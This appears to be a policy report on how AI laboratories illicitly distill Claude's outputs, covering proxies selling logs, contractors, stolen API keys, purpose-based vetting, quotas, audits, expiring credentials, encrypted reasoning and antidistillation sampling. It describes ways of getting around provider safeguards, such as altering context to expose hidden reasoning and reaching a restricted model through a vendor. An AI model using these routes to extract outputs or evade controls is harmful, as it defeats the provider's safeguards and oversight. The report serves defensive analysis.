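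The low prices alone prove little, because operators have other ways to cut their costs. They collect free trial credit, divide one flat-rate subscription among many users, and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some use stolen payment cards. Datasets of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin also circulate on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Some may come from proxy logs, but a developer with a legitimate account could have produced others. *Dark Token Economy*, a report by the security company SOCRadar, goes further than Qian and calls log harvesting the real source of money. But it describes much the same three sources of income and relies on the same outside audit of proxies, so it adds little independent support.

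That audit suggests that a laboratory buying logs labelled as Claude's might be training on the work of a much weaker model, possibly even one of the laboratory's own. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested 17 proxy services and found that many secretly replaced the requested model with a cheaper one. SOCRadar puts the rate at nearly half of all requests. On a medical test, the official version of one Gemini model got about 84% of answers right, while the models proxies sold under its name got 37%. The laboratory could filter out the bad answers, but this would take effort and leave less usable data.

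Transcripts from a vetted intermediary would probably be better in this respect. A company that sells a legal research tool or a coding assistant built on Claude has no reason to cheat its users in this way if it charges a normal price and has a reputation to protect. Its servers handle every request and response, and it may keep them for billing, support or quality control. It is technically in the same position as a transfer station, but differs in its contract with Anthropic and in what it chooses to do with its records. No source names a verified company that has sold such records, so this part of the route is inferred from what these companies could do.

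A company that would never sell its transcripts could still lose control of them. It might go bankrupt and sell its assets, or use an outside service to store and analyse the transcripts. The model's provider has probably never checked the other businesses that handle them, and a laboratory that buys them from one of those businesses doesn't have to agree to the provider's terms.

### Contractors and suppliers

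Large companies give much of their work to outside contractors, whose use of a model is hard for the provider to see. A bank could pass every check and have its own enterprise account with Anthropic, then hire a software firm abroad whose developers use a cheap proxy because their employer won't pay for Claude. The proxy's operator would then have the bank's code, Claude's suggestions and a record of which suggestions worked, even though Anthropic's check on the bank was accurate. SOCRadar considers an offshore team quietly using a proxy one of the more realistic ways Western companies become involved in this market.

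Contractors and employees with legitimate access can also pass it on. Qian lists the resale of unused quota from other people's accounts as one way proxies obtain cheap capacity. Someone who uses only a third of a company subscription might see little harm in selling the rest. The provider would still see a paying account in the name of a real company. It might notice requests from unfamiliar places, but it would have to work out whether an employee was travelling, the company had hired a new contractor, or someone was selling access.

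Data workers could also pass a model's outputs to a laboratory that has not asked for them. AI developers pay people to write example answers, rate responses and solve problems, and then train on the results. A worker who is paid per answer can save time by asking Claude and submitting its reply. The laboratory would then train on Claude's outputs while believing it had paid for human work. The worker would have a real identity and a real subscription. Unlike in a campaign aimed at one model, the worker uses whatever tool is convenient, and the laboratory may try to prevent it. Anthropic's disclosures attribute none of the copying to data workers, so this route is inferred.

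A contractor seems to have helped outsiders reach one of the most restricted models of 2026. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since Anthropic announced its limited release two weeks earlier. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly through a member who was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group also guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

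Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. Later that month, California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had reported revoking the unauthorised access and had no other concerns about access control. The access therefore looks well established, but the contractor's role rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

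Nobody has reported that the group trained a model on what it received, and Bloomberg's source said that it had not used Mythos for hacking. The group also reached the model through a supplier to Anthropic, whereas the argument about vetted customers concerns their own contractors. The incident is still relevant because Anthropic had chosen each Mythos customer individually, and choosing Apple or JPMorganChase did not affect who worked for a vendor. The approved customers have vendors too, in most cases far more than Anthropic does. If two weeks of unnoticed use is possible at a company trying to guard its most dangerous model, it is probably possible at some of its customers.

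### Stolen credentials

A customer can also supply training data without anyone connected to it knowing, if its API key is stolen. An API key is a secret string that a company's software sends with every request, and the provider treats whoever sends it as the company. Stolen keys are a documented source of access for copiers, although Anthropic has not said how much of the copying went through them.

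A thief with a stolen key can pass as its owner for weeks. In cases described in Anthropic's report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took companies' AI keys from their software suppliers. One attacker then used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to break into other organisations. These cases did not involve distillation, but the amount of text a copier could collect in that time would depend on the account's quota.

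The theft also began with a supplier, so the company that owned the key may have secured its own systems well. Anthropic requires some companies in its Cyber Verification Program to replace keys every seven days, but it does not require this of ordinary business customers. Weekly replacement would have reduced the thief's use of the key from three weeks to one, unless the thief could also steal the new key.

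The same criminals worked on such a large scale that stolen keys are probably not rare. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that developers had left in them. Another group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' Microsoft accounts in about 34 hours. These tokens let a thief act as a user who has already signed in. Most of these credentials would not have opened an AI account, but they indicate how many corporate logins a small group can collect, and the group would presumably keep any that turned out to be valuable.

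Figures on the resale trade cover access of every kind. Neither SOCRadar nor Qian separates stolen company keys from free trials, shared subscriptions and accounts opened with stolen cards. Qian adds that the share of stolen-card accounts is difficult to verify. According to SOCRadar, one reseller advertised 500 requests to a mid-range Claude model for 29 yuan, or about four dollars. Eight public software projects that openly help people resell access had collected about 172,000 stars in total on the developer site GitHub. A star shows only that somebody took an interest, so the number is a poor guide to sales.

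A key from an established company has advantages for a copier over a new account, because the company may have a large quota and its normal traffic can hide additional requests. According to CyberInsider's summary, the US agencies advise providers to look for enterprise-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions and for new accounts that reach their limits immediately. A company that has been a heavy user for two years would trigger neither warning. The agencies also list automated activity around the clock, which is normal for a business whose software uses the model. Providers could still notice other signs, such as requests from unfamiliar addresses, and the company would have a reason to investigate a sudden increase in its bill.

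Some companies have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests and responses. These agreements protect confidential work but leave the provider with less to examine if it later suspects theft or copying. Anthropic mentions abuse of zero data retention among the methods that researchers connected to hostile states have used to evade its biology controls, but it has not reported such abuse for distillation. Someone choosing among stolen keys to copy a model would have reason to prefer one from a company with such an agreement.

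### Whether a verified company has too much to lose

The main counterargument is that a verified company would be foolish to risk its position. Fake accounts are disposable. OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of connected accounts in a week, according to 新智元, and Qian found that a banned proxy can be replaced within hours. A real company can't replace its name, contract or the products it has built on the model that quickly.

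A simple calculation shows what this reply depends on. Let G be what a company would gain by copying, L what it would lose if the provider found out, and p the probability that this happens. The threat deters a company that cares only about money if

p × L > G

Suppose copying would save the company $20 million and discovery would cost it $200 million. The threat of punishment deters the company if it thinks its chance of discovery is above one in ten. An identity check increases L, the loss from discovery, because the provider knows whom to punish. It raises p, the chance of discovery, much less, since the company's identity documents look the same whether or not it is training on the outputs. If the company thinks the chance is one in a hundred, L would have to reach $2 billion to deter it.

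The reply is persuasive for honest companies with a lot of business at stake. Most don't want to train a rival model, and those that are tempted have lawyers who will point out the risk. The reply is less persuasive for a company whose main business is AI, because G may be enormous. xAI was well known and had plenty to lose, but it still trained partly on OpenAI's models, if Musk's answer was accurate. The public learned of this from his testimony.

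The reply does not apply in the same way to a front company, which may have no other business and whose owners can abandon it and register another. A provider could raise L by requiring a long trading history or a large deposit, but this would also keep out genuine startups. A patient laboratory could also meet the history requirement by buying an older company.

When outputs leave through an intermediary or a contractor, whoever gains from the copying is usually not the one who would lose the account. The bank in the earlier example would lose its access to Claude, while the proxy's operator would keep the money from the logs and the laboratory would keep the model. The threat of losing access could not have deterred the bank, because it never planned to copy anything. The bank might supervise its contractors more carefully if it knew that Anthropic would hold it responsible, but it could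 not have supervised the developers' use of a proxy it didn't know about. The threat is a stronger deterrent for a verified intermediary that is considering selling its own logs, because that company makes the decision itself and could lose its whole product.

The reply barely applies to stolen credentials, because the thief has no contract with the provider and the company that does is the victim. That company already has reasons to protect its keys, since a thief could run up its bill and may gain access to confidential material. A provider could also threaten to close the accounts of companies whose keys are stolen. Some companies would then protect their keys better, but others would have a reason to hide a theft they might otherwise have reported on the first day.

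## The case for vetting what customers do with the model

Illicit distillation may differ from ordinary use only in its purpose. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed copying by Chinese companies in early 2026, they treated it as a breach of their terms because the copiers meant to train competing models. Some AI companies and researchers therefore argue that providers should also vet what customers do. A provider would ask each customer what it needs the model for, limit its access to that use and keep checking after admitting it.

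### Trusted access in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic makes the strongest claim for this approach, in biology. Its filters could not reliably distinguish research on medicines from research on poisons, so it called trusted-user programmes "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological abilities. These programmes assess an applicant's purpose using evidence other than the requests sent to the model, such as the applicant's institution, stated project and existing controls.

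OpenAI runs several vetted-access programmes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission, and approved customers may use the programme only for the activities in their application. They also attest that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who oversees the programme. They must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI's *Request access*, which covers its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind, adds that organisations should admit only individuals with "a defined, approved need".

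OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* directs most companies to the Blue tier, which covers internal defensive work, and requires separate approval for Red, which covers more advanced work. When deciding what to allow, OpenAI considers the intended use as well as the applicant's identity and the risks.

The contract terms are strict. A customer may give access only to its own personnel and must report any material change to the information in its application. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone is using the programme for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI also removes the usual limits on a customer's liability under these terms, so a customer that breaks them could owe far more than under an ordinary contract.

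OpenAI and Anthropic built these programmes to prevent hacking and biological harm. On a plain reading of the terms, a security firm that trained a rival chatbot on Daybreak's outputs would be outside the firm's approved use, but the terms do not mention distillation. OpenAI doesn't present the vetting as sufficient even for hacking, and its *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

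Some researchers want similar rules for AI more generally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need, with logs that connect every use to an accountable party. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would extend know-your-customer rules from finance to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. It describes such rules as a way to verify "the identity and intent of clients", but it proposes enforcing them through logging, monitoring and turning away unverified users. Somebody would still have to infer clients' intent from who they are and what they do.

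*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends best practices for AI companies, which could include guidance on verifying enterprise customers. It also recommends that the government put foreign routing services on the Entity List if they lack adequate know-your-customer controls and copiers have used them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a less ambitious approach that four AI and cloud vendors already use to varying degrees. They keep request logs linked to each customer's identity, so a regulator can investigate later without the vendor having to judge which uses are concerning.

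### Inferring intent from conduct

A provider can ask what a customer intends and watch what it does, but it can't observe the intention itself. How far a piece of evidence should change the provider's estimate depends on how likely copiers and honest customers each are to produce it:

odds of copying after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | copier) ÷ P(evidence | honest customer)

Suppose a company promises to use Claude only for code review. Honest customers and copiers are almost equally likely to make that promise, so it hardly changes the odds that the company is a copier. But the promise makes later evidence more useful. If the company then sends thousands of geometry problems, the provider has a reason to ask why, because few honest code reviewers would do that. The same problems would be much weaker evidence of copying if the company had declared "general business use".

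Some designs help without anyone having to estimate intent. A quota limits how much anyone can collect, and a stolen credential is of little use the next day if it expires in an hour. The table compares six designs by what they reveal and by the route they cover: copying by the customer, by its contractors or intermediaries, or through a compromised tenant, meaning one that an outsider has broken into.

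| Design | What it reveals about intent | Main route covered | How it can fail | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use, with access limited to it | Little by itself, but later conduct may contradict it | The customer | The customer changes its plans or declares something very broad | Paperwork and waiting for each new use |
| Quota sized to that use | Almost nothing | All three, by limiting volume | Copying fits within the spare quota | Interrupted work when needs rise suddenly |
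| Duty to vet and log users and contractors | Whether a named person strayed from their task | Contractors and intermediaries | The customer is complicit or ignores its logs | Staff time and less privacy for workers |
| End-use statement with audits of training data | The most, but only after training | The customer | The customer hides data or trains elsewhere | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Environment the provider controls | Whether someone tries to export in bulk | The customer and its contractors | Text leaves in small amounts | Less confidentiality and awkward integration |
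| Short-lived credentials tied to a person or device | Nothing beyond who connected | A compromised tenant | An authorised user does the copying | Setup work and broken automation |

### Declared uses

Anybody can write a plausible purpose on a form, so Anthropic also asks some applicants for evidence of past work. To join the middle tier of its Cyber Verification Program, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with security certifications. It also needs public information about its services and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. A front company could register quickly, but it would need much longer to build such a record. An in-house team must give its name, leader and approximate size, and may add only its own members.

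This evidence shows that a firm tests systems, but not that it will use the model only for that, so the provider also has to enforce the limit on use. Anthropic and OpenAI do this partly through workspaces, which are separate areas of a company's account. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approval applies only to the workspaces an administrator assigns it to. If the company exceeds its limit on users, those workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit, which gives the company a reason to remove people who have moved to other work.

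But a person in an approved workspace can still ask about almost anything, because the approval relaxes Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards without confining the model to cybersecurity. To limit a customer to code review, the provider would need a tool that accepts only code changes, or staff and software that look for requests on other subjects.

A declaration that nobody enforces has little effect. The routing service OpenRouter lets users restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the setting is optional, as CNAS points out, so copiers can leave it off.

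Vetting burdens honest customers mainly by delaying them. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes a small vetting system run by Fontys ICT, a Dutch educational institution. Staff and students who want an expensive model hosted in the United States must explain why European-hosted models won't do, and "I need advanced reasoning" is not specific enough. Applicants usually hear back within three to five business days, and the paper reports that most well-supported requests succeed. The rules concern privacy and cost, but they suggest that an organisation can require applicants to state quite specific purposes without turning most of them away.

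Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier of its programme within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand has slowed middle-tier reviews. A large bank might use Claude for dozens of tasks, and waiting two weeks for each would be a serious burden.

Security and biology researchers get something in return for being vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, and approved researchers get a less restricted service. But a bank that already has general access would gain nothing from accepting tighter limits to prevent distillation, unless the provider offered a lower price or a stronger model.

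### Quotas that match the work

One developer's safety framework, apparently NVIDIA's, already includes a plan to screen the identities of users "with high output needs" and limit how many requests they can make in a given time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the plan and gives the framework 0% for evidence that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

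A purpose-based quota would start from the customer's declared work. If the work needs U exchanges a week and the provider allows a margin h for busy periods, then

quota = U × (1 + h)

Someone copying the model from inside a customer company can use whatever quota the honest work leaves over. Suppose the company says it needs 20,000 exchanges a week and gets a quota 50% higher, or 30,000. The copier can use 10,000 if the estimate was accurate, and 15,000 if the company really needs only 15,000. Honest companies have good reason to overestimate, because running out of quota stops their work.

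Quotas also don't limit the variety of a customer's prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes a copier's query budget, the total number of requests, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. A quota of 10,000 requests lets a copier send 10,000 problems once each or ask for ten answers to each of 1,000 problems. A limit on tokens would restrict long responses, but it would also penalise honest customers who review large programs.

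A provider could give every customer a small quota and raise it as the customer builds a good record. This would hinder operators who open new accounts and immediately use them as heavily as possible. It would work less well against a patient front company, and it would make the keys of long-standing customers more attractive to thieves. Honest customers would suffer most when their needs changed suddenly, for example if a company found a serious flaw and had to review all its code in a weekend.

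### Making customers vet their own users

A customer knows much more about its users than the provider does, including which project each person is working on. Supporters of purpose-based vetting want the provider to make customers use that knowledge.

Ordinary checks don't cover what customers do with the model. Litan, an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), noted that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not their individual users, and argued that dealing with misuse requires profiling users as well. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that verification would tie each developer to a single client organisation. That would make it harder for a contractor to use one client's access for someone else's work, but would cause trouble for honest freelancers with several clients.

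Anthropic has stricter rules for security firms that serve other businesses. Each service or product needs its own approval. If the firm's staff operate Claude, clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. If clients use a defensive tool themselves, they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model. Under these rules a client can collect very little of the model's output, but the security firm may still hold the raw output and could sell it.

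Routing services are a harder case because they exist to pass on prompts and responses. They can present their own credentials to the provider, so only they know which user sent a request. According to CNAS, they have no obligation to share that information and earn their money by processing as many requests as possible. A provider could create an obligation by requiring routing services to check their users and keep records as a condition of access. This would not help if a copier installed routing software on its own computers, because the copier would be responsible for vetting itself.

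The duty also fails if nobody reads the logs. A company with 400 developers may produce thousands of exchanges a day, more than its managers have time to read. Detailed logs also create a risk, because a complete record of what employees asked and what Claude answered is the dataset a copier wants. A company could reduce that risk by deleting the text quickly and keeping only a record of who used the model, when and for which project, but an investigator would then have less to examine.

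### End-use statements and audits

A provider could require each customer to sign an end-use statement, a promise about what it will do with the outputs, and to accept inspections of its training data. The trusted-access programmes have only part of this. OpenAI makes customers warrant that the information in their applications is true, and it can demand "additional documentation or assurances" before letting them continue. Neither its cybersecurity addendum nor its biology addendum gives it a right to inspect a customer's training data.

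An audit would look directly at the thing the ban forbids. The customer would list its training runs and datasets, and an auditor would take samples and look for the provider's outputs. If a fraction f of the records came from Claude and the auditor drew n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records came from Claude, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one in 10,000 did, the auditor would need to sample about 30,000 records to have the same chance. Both figures assume that the customer discloses all its data and that the auditor recognises Claude's writing, which are doubtful assumptions when the customer is trying to hide distillation.

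The auditor could recognise outputs by comparing them with the provider's records, but providers often delete these. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so most of the text would be gone before an annual audit. A provider could keep a short digital fingerprint of each response after deleting the text, but changing a few words in a copied response would prevent an exact match.

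An auditor could also test the customer's model instead of its data. *Policy Alignment* (2026) studies how an auditor could tell whether a developer used a particular prompt in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. The auditor must be able to query the student as it was before and after distillation and get the probability of every possible next token for any prompt. The auditor also needs the teacher's probabilities, in full or for the most likely tokens, and a reference set that includes some prompts the developer is known to have used.

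A cooperative company could provide all this, but one that denied copying would be unlikely to hand over a list of the prompts it had used to do it, and it might have deleted the earlier version of its student model. Distillation from saved text also works differently, so a provider couldn't assume that the same test would detect it.

An audit would burden some customers much more than others. A bank that trains no models could sign a statement saying so, and an auditor would have little to inspect. Training data is among Google's and Microsoft's most valuable secrets, and neither would willingly show it to Anthropic. They would find an independent auditor bound to secrecy more acceptable. But a customer could still train its model through another company or sell the outputs, so finding nothing in the customer's own data would not rule out distillation.

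### Keeping the work in a controlled environment

A provider could make customers work inside an environment it runs, instead of sending every response to their computers. Developers would upload code, read the model's comments on screen and export only what they needed. OpenAI similarly lets organisations without an enterprise account use GPT-Rosalind in a workspace it manages, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. That report does not mention limits on export, which matter most for distillation.

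Anthropic leaves more of the work to the customer. In the upper two tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, companies must attest that they control the devices their testers use and restrict outbound network traffic. These measures can make it harder for a tester to send a large archive to an outside server, but they do little if the company itself wants the archive.

Export limits can provide fairly good evidence that a customer is copying the model. An honest code reviewer needs the corrected program and perhaps a short explanation, but rarely 10,000 full transcripts. Someone who tries to download that many might be making a backup or responding to a regulator, so the provider would still have to ask why. A careful copier would avoid the question by exporting a little each day or using software that reads text from the screen.

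The environment also can't withhold the work the customer is paying for. If Claude writes a program, the customer has to be able to take it away and run it, and a copier can train on it. The provider can withhold the discussion around the program, which makes the output less useful to a copier but leaves honest developers less able to understand why Claude made a change.

Confidentiality would be the biggest obstacle for many companies. According to CNAS, Amazon promises users of its Bedrock platform that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider. A bank that chose Bedrock for that reason would be reluctant to move its code into an environment that Anthropic runs. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations use cloud infrastructure they control to store the data Anthropic requires them to retain.

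### Credentials that expire

A thief can use a stolen credential to collect at most its hourly quota times the number of hours it works. With a quota of 1,000 exchanges an hour, a credential that works for three weeks would yield up to 504,000, while one that expires after an hour would yield up to 1,000 unless the thief can obtain another.

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived keys, even in the lowest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. It recommends workload identity federation instead, in which a customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already uses and receives a temporary token. Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme have needed a passkey stored in hardware, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without one keep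 their accounts but return to the standard level of access.

A hardware passkey is much harder to steal or resell than a password, because the user needs the device to sign in. It also makes it harder for an employee to sell spare quota to a stranger. But an attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to use the employee's open session, and an employee who copies outputs can still sign in normally. The drawbacks for honest customers are mostly technical. Old scripts stop working, people lose their devices, and small companies may have nobody who can set up the new system.

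### A bank and its contractor

Suppose a bank has a licence to use Claude for code review. Its developers make about 20,000 exchanges a week, and its quota is 30,000. The bank hires a software firm to help, and several months later one of the firm's engineers, without the bank's knowledge, starts collecting general reasoning data to sell to an AI laboratory. The engineer sends Claude 2,000 problems a week in mathematics, law and logic and asks for a full explanation each time.

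If Anthropic repeated the identity check, it would find nothing wrong, because the customer is still the same bank. The quota wouldn't stop the engineer either, because total use has risen to 22,000 exchanges, which is still 8,000 below the limit.

The declared use gives Anthropic a better chance of spotting distillation, since questions about contract law have no obvious place in code review. But Anthropic might not reliably find off-topic questions in the bank's traffic, and the engineer could disguise them. For example, the engineer could turn a logic puzzle into a request for a program that solves it, with a comment explaining every step.

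The bank is in the best position to notice. It knows which code needed review that week and who was responsible for it. If it logs each person's use of the model and compares the logs with its development records, it will find 2,000 exchanges from one engineer that match no code in those records. Vetting the engineer beforehand would probably not have helped, because a background check would have found no history of misconduct.

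Audit rights over the bank's training data would not reveal the scheme. The bank trains no model and has kept its promise, and the laboratory that bought the transcripts made no such promise. Anthropic could require the bank to extend the audit to its contractors. An auditor might then find the transcripts on the engineer's computer, unless the engineer had already delivered and deleted them.

A controlled environment would interfere much more. If the bank's tool accepts only proposed code changes and returns only comments on them, the engineer can't send the problems in their original form. An export limit might also catch the transfer of thousands of transcripts. Short-lived credentials would stop the engineer from using an old key after the contract ended, but they would change nothing before then, because the engineer would be using a valid login of their own.

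If the bank's managers had organised the collection, they would have no reason to report what they found in the logs, and an audit of the bank's own data would be much more useful. If a thief were using the engineer's key from another country, credentials tied to a device would be the best protection, and a signed statement would be useless.

Suppose the bank finds the 2,000 exchanges and confronts the engineer, who claims to have been testing Claude for another of the bank's projects. The bank could not tell from the logs alone whether that was true. To show a breach of the distillation ban in its ordinary terms, Anthropic would have to connect the exchanges to the training of a competing model. Under a licence that covers only code review, the exchanges would be a breach whatever the engineer meant to do with them, and Anthropic could cut off the engineer's access that day.

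## The case for protecting the outputs

A provider can make distillation less rewarding by changing what its model returns, without working out who is copying. In the bank example, the engineer's scheme depended on nobody reading the logs. If the 2,000 explanations a week had taught a student model very little, the laboratory would have had less reason to buy them, even if the bank never noticed the scheme. The protection also stays with the text, so it works the same way whether an approved customer trains on a response, an intermediary sells it, or a thief collects it with a stolen key.

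Anthropic uses several protections of this kind, but in September it wrote that no single safeguard could solve the problem.

### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

The simplest method is to withhold the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting in the API returns Claude's exact reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model or no reasoning at all, the default on recent models. They pay for the full reasoning in either case.

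A summary leaves out very little when the problem is easy. Anthropic's example is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary contains every step of the calculation, ending with 21, and the answer names the method, so a student could learn the method from them. On a long programming task, the summary leaves out much more, including most of the failed attempts and the reasons Claude gave them up.

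Anthropic trained models on Claude Opus 4.8's outputs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported that a model trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI's comparison of traces with summaries also favored traces.

How much protection those 8.6 points represent depends on the student's score before training, which 许 does not report. If the student started at 60%, training on summaries produced more than half the improvement that training on full traces did, but if it started at 70%, summaries produced only about a sixth. Either way, the student trained on summaries could solve most of the test problems.

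During a long task, Claude works better if it can build on the full trace of its reasoning from earlier requests. A coding agent, for example, may read a file, run a test and edit the program in separate requests. Anthropic therefore sends the customer an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer can't read. The customer's software stores this copy and returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude.

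Anthropic later added a check called preserved thinking, which lets Claude use the encrypted reasoning only if the customer's software returns it with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the reasoning and lets Claude answer without it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers commonly alter this context to expose the hidden reasoning.

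Honest developers alter it too, since their software may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders, or give Claude new tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for these techniques, but developers have to rebuild their integrations to use them. If they remove the reasoning instead, Claude may use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Deleting confidential material has also become more awkward. The developer version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* tells customers who remove a password or personal data from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning that came after it. A bank that routinely strips account numbers from its records would lose some of Claude's reasoning each time.

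### Which accounts the protections cover

Anthropic's September report said that preserved thinking applied to new API accounts. Established customers were exempt on four models, and still are. The exemption depends on when the customer opened the account.

| Protection | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or nothing in place of the trace | Covered | Covered |
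| Encrypted reasoning | Covered | Covered |
| Fixed context on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Exempt |
| Fixed context on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Reasoning usable only in the account that produced it or a linked one, on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Covered |

The same dates apply to customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. They also apply whether or not a customer has been vetted. A hospital that Anthropic verified in September has to keep the context fixed on all six models, while someone who opened a self-service account in August with an email address and a card is exempt on four of them.

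Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This makes sense against an operator like the one who supplied Alibaba, who has to keep opening accounts to replace banned ones. It helps less against copying through established companies. A software firm that has been a customer for two years is exempt on the four models, and so is anyone using a key stolen from it.

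However, the exemption removes only one barrier. An older account still receives a summary at most, and its encrypted traces remain unreadable. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. The description of these classifiers lists the models they protect and mentions no exemption for older accounts.

Anthropic dropped the exemption for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that only organisations verified through its programmes can use Mythos 5.2. The customers it has examined most closely therefore face the same check as everyone else. An old account can still avoid the check by choosing one of the other four models, but these are weaker teacher models.

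Tying reasoning to an account mainly hinders copiers who move their transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects a customer whose transcript leaks, because an outsider can't use the encrypted part. It does little to stop an employee or contractor working inside the account, and Anthropic automatically links accounts with the same parent organisation.

### Anthropic's October results

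On 12 October, Anthropic announced a 90 to 99% reduction in the number of hidden reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure does not measure how many answers, programs or summaries distillers collected, or how good their models were afterwards.

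It also covers only copiers that Anthropic recognised. A verified company that quietly saved Claude's answers would have been missing from the total both before and after the new methods. At the time, older accounts were exempt from preserved thinking on every model that had it, because Fable 5.2 was not yet out. 许 does not divide the reduction between old and new accounts, so the reduction may come mostly from new accounts, where Anthropic had found the most abuse.

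A reduction this large is still good evidence that the methods work against known campaigns, although Anthropic calls the evidence early. Part of the reduction may have come from copiers moving to another company's model, as Zhipu did after failing with Fable 5, or becoming harder to recognise. Either would lower Anthropic's count without reducing distillation overall.

Besides hiding reasoning, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It now gives a smaller quota to accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and its classifiers block individual requests. The results therefore do not show how well protecting outputs would work for a provider that made no attempt to identify copiers.

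According to 许, the classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguards Anthropic uses against biological weapons. If that rate applies to honest requests, the bank with 20,000 exchanges a week could expect at most about 20 to be wrongly blocked. Wrong blocks would probably happen more often to some customers, such as a tutoring company that asks Claude to explain every step of a solution, because its requests resemble a copier's much more closely than a bank's code reviews do.

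Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. It wants repeated attempts to cost copiers money, but honest customers also pay when a safeguard blocks them by mistake. The sums are small. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost 40 cents if Anthropic charged for all the input. Twenty a week would cost the bank $8. The bank would probably care more if a block stopped an automated job halfway.

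Anthropic has said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing copiers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. It also acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and illicit distillers are paying customers. Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences, because copiers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. A provider that protects its outputs may not need to judge its customers, but it still depends on its competitors to protect theirs.

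### Text that trains a student badly

Honest developers lose part of Claude's explanations when its reasoning trace is hidden. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the full trace but choosing its words so that a model trained on it learns badly.

A model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next token. Antidistillation sampling shifts the choice towards candidates that would harm a student model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it estimates the harm using a small proxy model of its own.

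Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on a set of problems, such as mathematics questions. Training the proxy on a token changes its parameters slightly, in the direction that makes the token more probable. For a very small change, the effect on the error is proportional to

Δ(token) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(token | text so far; θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If Δ is positive, learning the token makes the proxy worse at the problems.

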